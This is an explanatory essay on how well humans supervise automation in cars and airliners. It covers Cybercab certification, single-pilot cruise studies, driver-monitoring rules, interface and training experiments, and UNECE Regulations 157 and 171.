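Most driverless taxis still have a steering wheel, though companies do not expect passengers to use it. Tesla's Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Tesla began carrying paying passengers in a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, many of which were written when every car had a driver. Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets all the standards that apply to it. On the day the service began, NHTSA opened an audit of the process and technical data behind that certification. NHTSA will examine how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to this kind of car. The audit concerns certification and is not evidence of how well the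 Cybercab drives.

The occupant does not meet the intervention condition at all. A passenger can call for help, but cannot brake for a child or steer round a stopped lorry. If Tesla supports the Cybercab the way it said in March that it supports its Austin service, a remote operator can talk to the passenger and move the car slowly once it has stopped, but no human can correct it at speed.

In October NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, including the Cybercab, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes, and the evidence so far is three links to video footage. If the allegation is true, Tesla has to correct the Cybercab's speeding, whereas the driver of an ordinary car could slow down as soon as they noticed it.

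Removing the driver avoids many problems. Nobody can misread the mode or switch the steering off by accident, and nobody has to respond to a takeover request within the few seconds that experiments usually allow. Whether removing the driver is worthwhile depends on how good the driver was at rescuing the automation when it failed. If *p* is the chance that the automation fails and *q* is the chance that a supervising driver then fails to rescue it, the risk is *p* × *q* with the driver and *p* without.

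If drivers safely handle nine in ten failures, a driverless car has to fail a tenth as often to be equally safe, or half as often if they handle only half. The case for removing the driver is therefore strongest where people are worst at supervising. A car that stops safely when it detects a problem also lowers *p*, but only if it identifies the problem correctly, which the Cruise car did not.

Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers in the same areas. The company made this comparison itself, and it measures the car and the remote staff together, as Koopman asks. Because the comparison is with people driving ordinary cars, it does not show what an attentive supervisor on board would have added.

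### One pilot in the cockpit

Aviation regulators distinguish two ways to reduce an airline crew. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots take off and land together, but one rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole way. Long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that two can stay at the controls while others sleep. With eMCO, an airline could fly some of those routes with only two pilots.

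The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas from a group led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, which reported in 2025. The researchers identified hazards that appear or get worse when one pilot leaves, and assessed whether the proposed safeguards would bring the risk back to the level of today's two-pilot flights. They concluded that eMCO could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe with current cockpit designs.

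A pilot flying alone may fall ill, fall asleep or need the toilet, and nobody checks what they type into the flight management system. A colleague they call back may have just woken up, which slows thinking for several minutes, and will not know what has been happening.

Supporters of eMCO had to show that it was equally safe and could not, but the study did not show that eMCO is dangerous. The finding is also limited to cockpits designed for two people, and a cockpit built for one might do better. The same objection applies to simulator trials that NASA and the FAA ran in the 2010s with a Boeing 737 flight deck. Pilots flying alone had a much higher workload, especially when something failed, but the flight deck was designed for two pilots to share the work.

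A rough calculation shows how much the second pilot contributes against sudden illness. Aviation doctors often use a 1% chance of incapacitation per year as a benchmark. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about 1.1 in a million per hour. During five hours alone, the chance is

5 × 0.01 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.0000057,

or about one flight in 175,000. The chance that two pilots independently fall ill during the same five hours is that number squared, about one in 31 billion. Real illnesses are not always independent, since two pilots may eat the same food or breathe the same smoke. And the resting pilot in eMCO is still on board, so the automation only has to keep the aircraft safe until that person has woken up and taken over. Whether it can do so depends on what else is going wrong.

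Both sides can cite Air France 447. The flight had three pilots, but the captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected and returned about a minute and a half later, probably too late. A pilot woken from sleep could hardly return faster. On the other hand, two pilots were at the controls throughout, and the second did not prevent the stall.

Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault have worked towards extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies during the cruise while the other rests. Supporters argue that a second pilot adds little during a quiet cruise, that a pilot who has slept will be more alert for the landing, and that automation can take over if the pilot at the controls collapses. Some small aircraft can already land themselves when a passenger presses a button. The European Cockpit Association and other pilots' unions reply that the real aim is to save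 money, and that the second pilot catches errors and shares the work when several things go wrong at once.

The unions have an interest in the number of pilots, and manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that need fewer. EASA has since turned its attention to cockpit technology that could help two-pilot crews. The records of malfunctions on ordinary flights do not show how often both pilots were needed to deal with them. Airlines could find out while flights still have two pilots, by recording how often one corrects the other during the cruise and what would have happened without the correction.

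## Which remedies have been tested and what rules require

One answer to poor supervision is to take the supervisor out of the vehicle. The other remedies leave a person in charge and try to help them supervise better, through monitoring, clearer displays, training, better-timed takeover requests or a different division of the work. Researchers have tested most of these, usually in simulators and over a single session. Regulators have made some of them compulsory, but not always those with the best evidence.

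### Driver monitoring

Ford's driver monitoring system limits how long a driver can look away at one time, but hardly limits the total time spent looking away. The alternative is to add up that time over a longer period.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings, introduced criteria of both kinds in 2023. One applies when a driver looks away for about three seconds without a break. The other applies when short looks away add up to ten seconds within any 30, and only a look at the road of about two seconds clears the total. A driver who keeps looking away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2, and so never gets an alert from Ford's system, reaches the ten-second total after

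4.8 + 0.2 + 4.8 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 10.4 seconds.

The driver in the San Antonio crash was looking away from the road for an estimated 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a cumulative limit would probably have produced an extra alert. Whether the alert would have come early enough depends on when he last took a long look at the road. A cumulative limit also produces more alerts for harmless behaviour, such as several quick looks at a map before a junction, and annoyed drivers may ignore the alerts or stop using the system. It also can't detect that a driver is looking at a phone held in line with the road, because the system would have to recognise the phone itself.

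The IIHS, the American insurers' research body, published its first ratings of safeguards on Level 2 systems in 2024. To score well, a system has to monitor the driver's gaze and hands and escalate quickly through several kinds of alert. If the driver doesn't respond, it has to slow the car and stay off for the rest of the trip. Of the first 14 systems, the IIHS rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

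These criteria describe the equipment, and drivers might ignore even a well-designed alert. In another IIHS study from 2024, 14 volunteers drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They usually responded within seconds, and the warnings escalated less often over the weeks. Alerts do change behaviour, but the cars checked for force on the steering wheel, so the volunteers may mainly have learned when to nudge it. The study had no comparison group without alerts, and it can't show whether the drivers would have been quicker to notice a hazard.

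Some drivers deliberately defeat the monitoring, and Banks, Plant and Stanton conclude in *Driving aviation forward* that measures against driver disengagement have so far failed to produce the behaviour their designers wanted. Better cameras may work better, but they still measure only where the driver's eyes point. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. This agrees with Endsley's point that someone can watch the road and still be out of the loop.

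### Displays and explanations

A redesigned display barely helped the 16 drivers in Gothenburg. The lead researcher of that study had earlier reviewed 25 simulator experiments on takeover interfaces. Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, reports that urgent sounds consistently shortened takeover times. Putting the request on the device the driver was using made no difference, nor did projecting information onto the view of the road. Situation awareness improved when the car gave the reason for the takeover request, showed its surroundings while it drove, or suggested what to do next.

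Most of the 25 experiments found some benefit from a more advanced interface. Quite a few found none, and a few found harm, which Kim thinks may be due to information overload. Similar designs helped in one experiment but not in another. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, so the interfaces are probably somewhat less effective than these experiments suggest.

The kind of information seems to matter more than the amount. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues tested spoken messages in a simulated car that braked by itself. Drivers performed poorly when the message only described the action ("the car is braking"). They drove better and were happier when it gave the reason ("obstacle ahead"). They drove most safely when it gave both, but they liked this less than hearing the reason alone. A manufacturer that chose the message customers preferred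 would therefore not choose the safest one.

A display can also show how uncertain the automation is. In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) continuously showed some of their 59 simulator drivers how able the car was to drive itself. These drivers trusted the automation less than the others and took over faster when they had to, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. This combination is close to ideal at Level 3, because the driver can relax when the automation's uncertainty is low, but the extra time looking away would be dangerous at Level 2.

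Such a display helps only if the system's confidence estimate drops early enough for the driver to react. The Ford in Philadelphia detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before hitting it, so a display of uncertainty about that car would have appeared far too late. If the system makes an error while its confidence estimate stays high, the display would show the driver nothing unusual.

Many interface studies measure trust and treat an increase as an improvement. Kim tested four displays for Level 2 driving in a simulator. The displays showed either the surrounding traffic alone or the car's planned manoeuvres as well, and some added sound. All four raised trust, perceived safety and acceptance, and announcing manoeuvres by sound worked best. In the most critical events the drivers still did not fully trust the car, which is reassuring. But a display doesn't make the car better at driving, so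 raising trust helps only drivers who trusted the car too little, and makes things worse for those who already trusted it too much. Feng (2026) also points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that people can rate takeover information more highly without gaining any situation awareness from it.

### Training

Unlike carmakers, airlines can make their operators practise. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. This is in some tension with Casner and colleagues' finding that manual skills were mostly intact. Perhaps pilots keep enough skill to fly safely but lose some precision. The two groups of pilots also differ in other ways, so the comparison is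 weaker evidence than an experiment that gave some pilots extra practice.

Landman and colleagues, who had shown that surprise makes stall recovery harder, later tested a way to train for it. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), ten pilots practised control problems in a predictable order, and another ten practised the same problems in varied, unpredictable scenarios. The second group took longer to identify the failures during practice, but they understood the problem better and performed better in a surprise test afterwards. An airline that judged the two courses by how quickly pilots identified failures during practice would therefore choose the less effective one.

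The experiment was small, and the surprise test came right after the practice, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts. Since 2019, the FAA has required US airlines to train pilots repeatedly in full stalls, recovery from upsets and flying by hand without reliable airspeed. This training covers what the Air France copilots had never practised. Whether it helps pilots respond to a surprise on a quiet night flight depends partly on how predictable airlines make the sessions.

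Drivers get much less training. Sportillo, Paljic and Ojeda (2018), in *Get Ready for Automated Driving Using Virtual Reality*, compared three ways of introducing 60 people to Level 3. Those who had practised takeovers in a virtual-reality headset or a simple simulator responded better in a test drive than those who had studied a manual. This is plausible because Zhang and colleagues found that a single takeover makes the next one faster. But again the test came straight after the training. An owner may not get a takeover request for months, and no one knows how much of a half-hour lesson they will retain by then. The Gothenburg drivers made mistakes within minutes of a personal explanation, although they had only listened to it and had not practised.

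### Preparing the driver to take over

A car can also make taking over easier by preparing the driver in stages. A first message might ask them to look up and a second to take the wheel. For takeovers that the car can schedule, Kim proposes also letting road noise gradually back into the cabin, but presents this as an untested design idea.

In newer proposals, a language model prepares the driver to take over. Feng describes a car approaching roadworks that asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready." A glance is normally evidence of attention, but this one may show only that the driver is cooperative, because the car asked for it. The car could then test the driver's understanding by asking which lane is open, but at 130 km/h a four-second exchange takes up about 144 metres of road and some of the attention the driver needs for the takeover.

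Feng's review, which reports no new experiment, finds that conversation can change how sleepy drivers feel and how engaged they look, but there is not yet evidence that it helps them take over better. Feng also argues that researchers should report how often a system wrongly classifies a driver as ready, as well as its average accuracy. The same measure would be useful for testing time budgets adapted to the driver, because even the best model in the Delft experiment was wrong by almost a second on average. Until predictions are reliable for the slowest drivers, a long fixed budget is safer where the car's sensors reach far enough ahead to allow one.

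### The case against the middle ground

All these remedies rely on a person to supervise or stand by. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, argue instead that a task should belong either to the person or to the automation, and that everything in between causes trouble. They largely follow Bainbridge's reasoning that people lose practice and then have to step in at the hardest moment. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, they say engineers should leave a task under human control until automation can do all of it, then automate it fully.

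They make an exception for small tasks that need no conscious thought or are beyond human ability, such as stability control. For everything else, they would use the same sensors to inform drivers instead of replacing them. Their example is adaptive cruise control, which was justified partly by the fact that over a quarter of road collisions are rear-end collisions. This suggests that drivers misjudge how fast they are closing on the car in front. A display could show them the gap and the closing speed, or carmakers could redesign the backs of cars to make both easier to judge. The driver would keep control throughout, so no takeover would be needed.

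Some evidence supports this. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that automation did the most harm when it went from analysing information to choosing an action. Crash statistics are also better for collision warnings and emergency braking than for Level 2. But drivers can offset a safety benefit by driving faster, and Young and Stanton cite a warning that this might happen with better night vision.

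The main reply is that full automation is not available in all conditions. Young and Stanton agree and expect full automation of driving to take several decades. They also cite a model in which automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Given that result, their demand for "perfect reliability" looks much too strict. If an automated car sometimes fails but still has fewer serious crashes than a well-supported driver would have on the same roads, keeping it off those roads leads to more deaths.

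A weaker version of the principle still holds despite this objection. Driverless taxis do the whole driving task within a limited area and take no trips outside it, so they have reached full automation in some places and not in others. Such a limit is harder to apply to a private car whose owner wants to drive from a mapped motorway to a village. Either the owner takes over at the exit, which is at least predictable, or the car stops and waits. An airliner can't stop and wait, and Young and Stanton acknowledge that flying the whole of a long flight by hand is open to debate.

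Shared control is another way to keep the driver active. The driver and the automation both act on the steering wheel, so the driver feels a gentle force towards the automation's intended path and can push against it. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022), De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink disagreed about its merits. One argued that shared control avoids the familiar problems of supervision. Another argued that traded control, in which the whole task is handed back and forth, is more promising for road safety. They compromised, concluding that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones. Young and Stanton cite the paper in support of limiting automation, although shared control is itself a middle ground between manual and automated driving.

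When a person and an automated system share control, there must also be a rule for which one prevails if they disagree. Banks and colleagues distinguish "hard" automation, which can override the person, from "soft" automation, which the person can override. Airbus has traditionally favoured hard automation and Boeing soft. Cars use both, since emergency braking acts by itself and lane-keeping gives way to the driver. Banks and colleagues find no evidence that either type is better. Most of the accidents involving a mismatch between crew and automation happened on Airbus aircraft, but Boeing aircraft had more of the other kinds of accident.

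### What Regulation 157 requires at Level 3

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries outside Europe also use. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It limited these systems to 60 km/h when it came into force in 2021, and has allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023. A takeover, which the regulation calls a transition, works like this:

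1. The car issues a takeover request. For an event it knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before getting there if nobody responds. For anything unexpected, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
2. It turns off any film or game on its own screens and keeps driving.
3. After four seconds at the latest, it makes the request more insistent.
4. The driver takes hold of the wheel. The car hands over if it can also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking mainly at the road.
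5. If the driver has not responded, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless something has failed severely. It normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared, and the driver can't use the system again until they have restarted the car.

Suppose a car at 130 km/h keeps its speed for the full ten seconds and then brakes at that rate. From the request to a standstill, it covers

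36.1 × 10 + 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 361 + 163 = 524 metres.

The car can give that much notice of a motorway exit because the exit is on its map. It may not be able to see a fallen load half a kilometre away, so under Regulation 157 the active system must handle every situation, including its own failures, and brake fully if a collision is imminent. A driver who responds too slowly should therefore end up in a stationary car, whereas in most takeover experiments a driver who does nothing hits the obstacle.

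The remaining danger is that the car may stop in its own lane if it can't reach the hard shoulder. Its hazard lights will be on, but the drivers behind must still avoid it.

The car must also detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, within the last 30 seconds. Without them it gives a warning, and after 15 more seconds it must request a takeover. If a driver falls asleep and each of these steps takes as long as the rule allows, the minimal risk manoeuvre can start no sooner than 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds after the last sign that they were awake. The car is meant to drive competently throughout, so this delay is less alarming than it would be at Level 2.

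Several of these requirements fit what experiments have found. Few drivers in takeover studies need more than ten seconds. Drivers take hold of the wheel before they understand the situation, so it makes sense to check their attention as well as their hands. When the driver switches the system off, it must not drop back to continuous steering or speed control, so drivers who expect Level 2 at that point, as two did in Gothenburg, will be wrong in every car that complies. But UNECE does not say which experiments the ten seconds came from, and the procedure does not cover the half-minute or more that drivers need to steer steadily again. The regulation also includes models of an attentive human driver, but these are guidance on which collisions the car itself should be able to avoid.

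### What Regulation 171 requires at Level 2

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies to Level 2 systems, and its introduction openly describes the problem. The better the system, it warns, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise. It then relies mainly on monitoring. For a driver who looks away and keeps looking away at more than 10 km/h, the original text sets these limits:

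| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Asked the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 s | Repeated this more strongly, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 s | Told the driver to take control at once | 469 m |
| 18 s | Begun to bring itself to a stop | 650 m |

As in Ford's system, the first limit is five seconds, and a look back at the road can count after as little as 0.2 seconds. Authorities can ask for a longer look, because it has to be long enough for the situation. Manufacturers must also have a strategy for repeated short looks away, such as requiring a longer look back. But the regulation does not limit the total time spent looking away, as Euro NCAP does with its ten seconds in 30. Whether a driver like the one in San Antonio would get an alert therefore depends on what each manufacturer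 proposes and each authority accepts.

These numbers have less support from experiments than those for Level 3. The NTSB cites a study in which people often missed hazards they saw only briefly, which is a reason to doubt that 0.2 seconds is enough to restore a driver's awareness. The delay matters more at Level 2 because the car may not detect the hazard. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver's mind has wandered.

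Other requirements deal with faults that investigators found in crashes. The car must have emergency braking, and Level 2 assistance may not suppress it. Unlike Ford's function, the system may not let the driver set a standing margin above the speed limit. Manufacturers must document any limit of the system that the car can't detect and justify to the authority why this is safe. They must also explain the system's limitations to owners in plain language, although the regulation notes that nobody can guarantee owners will read or understand the explanation. If a driver keeps ignoring the alerts, the system must become unavailable for the rest of the trip, but this is required only after the car has had to start stopping itself more than once.

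An authority assesses a system by auditing the manufacturer's documents, testing the vehicle, and having the manufacturer monitor cars in service. Only this monitoring is sure to involve ordinary drivers who are used to the system, and it happens after the cars have been sold.

The rules have since become more permissive. In January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed hands-free driving on motorways and letting the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of a new series of amendments to Regulation 171 that June. ETSC objects that the driver is still fully responsible for what the car does, and that people are bad at this kind of supervision. ETSC probably underrates one advantage of the change, since a driver watching the road with their hands in their lap may be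 safer than one holding the wheel and reading a phone. That is a reason to monitor drivers' eyes, but it doesn't justify dropping hand monitoring.

At the same June meetings, UNECE adopted a separate regulation for cars that do all the driving themselves. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes it as the first global regulation of its kind, with common safety requirements and a shared method for checking them. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, says it wants regulators to ensure that responsibility does not pass to the user while the automation is driving, and to define clearly what a "fallback user" must do.

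### Aviation rules and the position in the United States

Airliner certification already comes close to meeting the three conditions in the USDOT definition. European and American rules for large aircraft require that the behaviour of cockpit equipment be predictable and unambiguous to a trained crew, and that the crew be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. Manufacturers usually demonstrate compliance partly by having pilots try the equipment. These trials test human performance, but their value depends on which failures the manufacturer chooses to simulate, as the 737 MAX showed.

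In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leave more independent systems for later. The proposal applies the principles of the EU's AI Act to aviation. Under the Act, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. It is fairly easy to demonstrate that people can override or stop a system. Keeping them alert to over-reliance is harder, since decades of training have not reliably done so, and a developer could meet that requirement on paper with a warning in the manual. Under a stricter reading, the developer would have to test whether pilots catch a wrong recommendation after working with the system for weeks.

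The United States does not apply UNECE's regulations. When the NTSB reported on the two Ford crashes in 2026, no federal standard required a Level 2 system to monitor its driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* lists the United States among the markets that endorsed the new rules for self-driving cars, but the endorsement does not by itself change American law. In practice, the pressure on American carmakers to monitor drivers comes from ratings, lawsuits and the threat of a recall.

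American regulators learn about many of the crashes because manufacturers have to report them. Europe approves Level 2 systems before they go on sale but, as ETSC complains, has no central agency that collects crash reports and investigates them, so it has no good way to tell whether a five-second limit was short enough.
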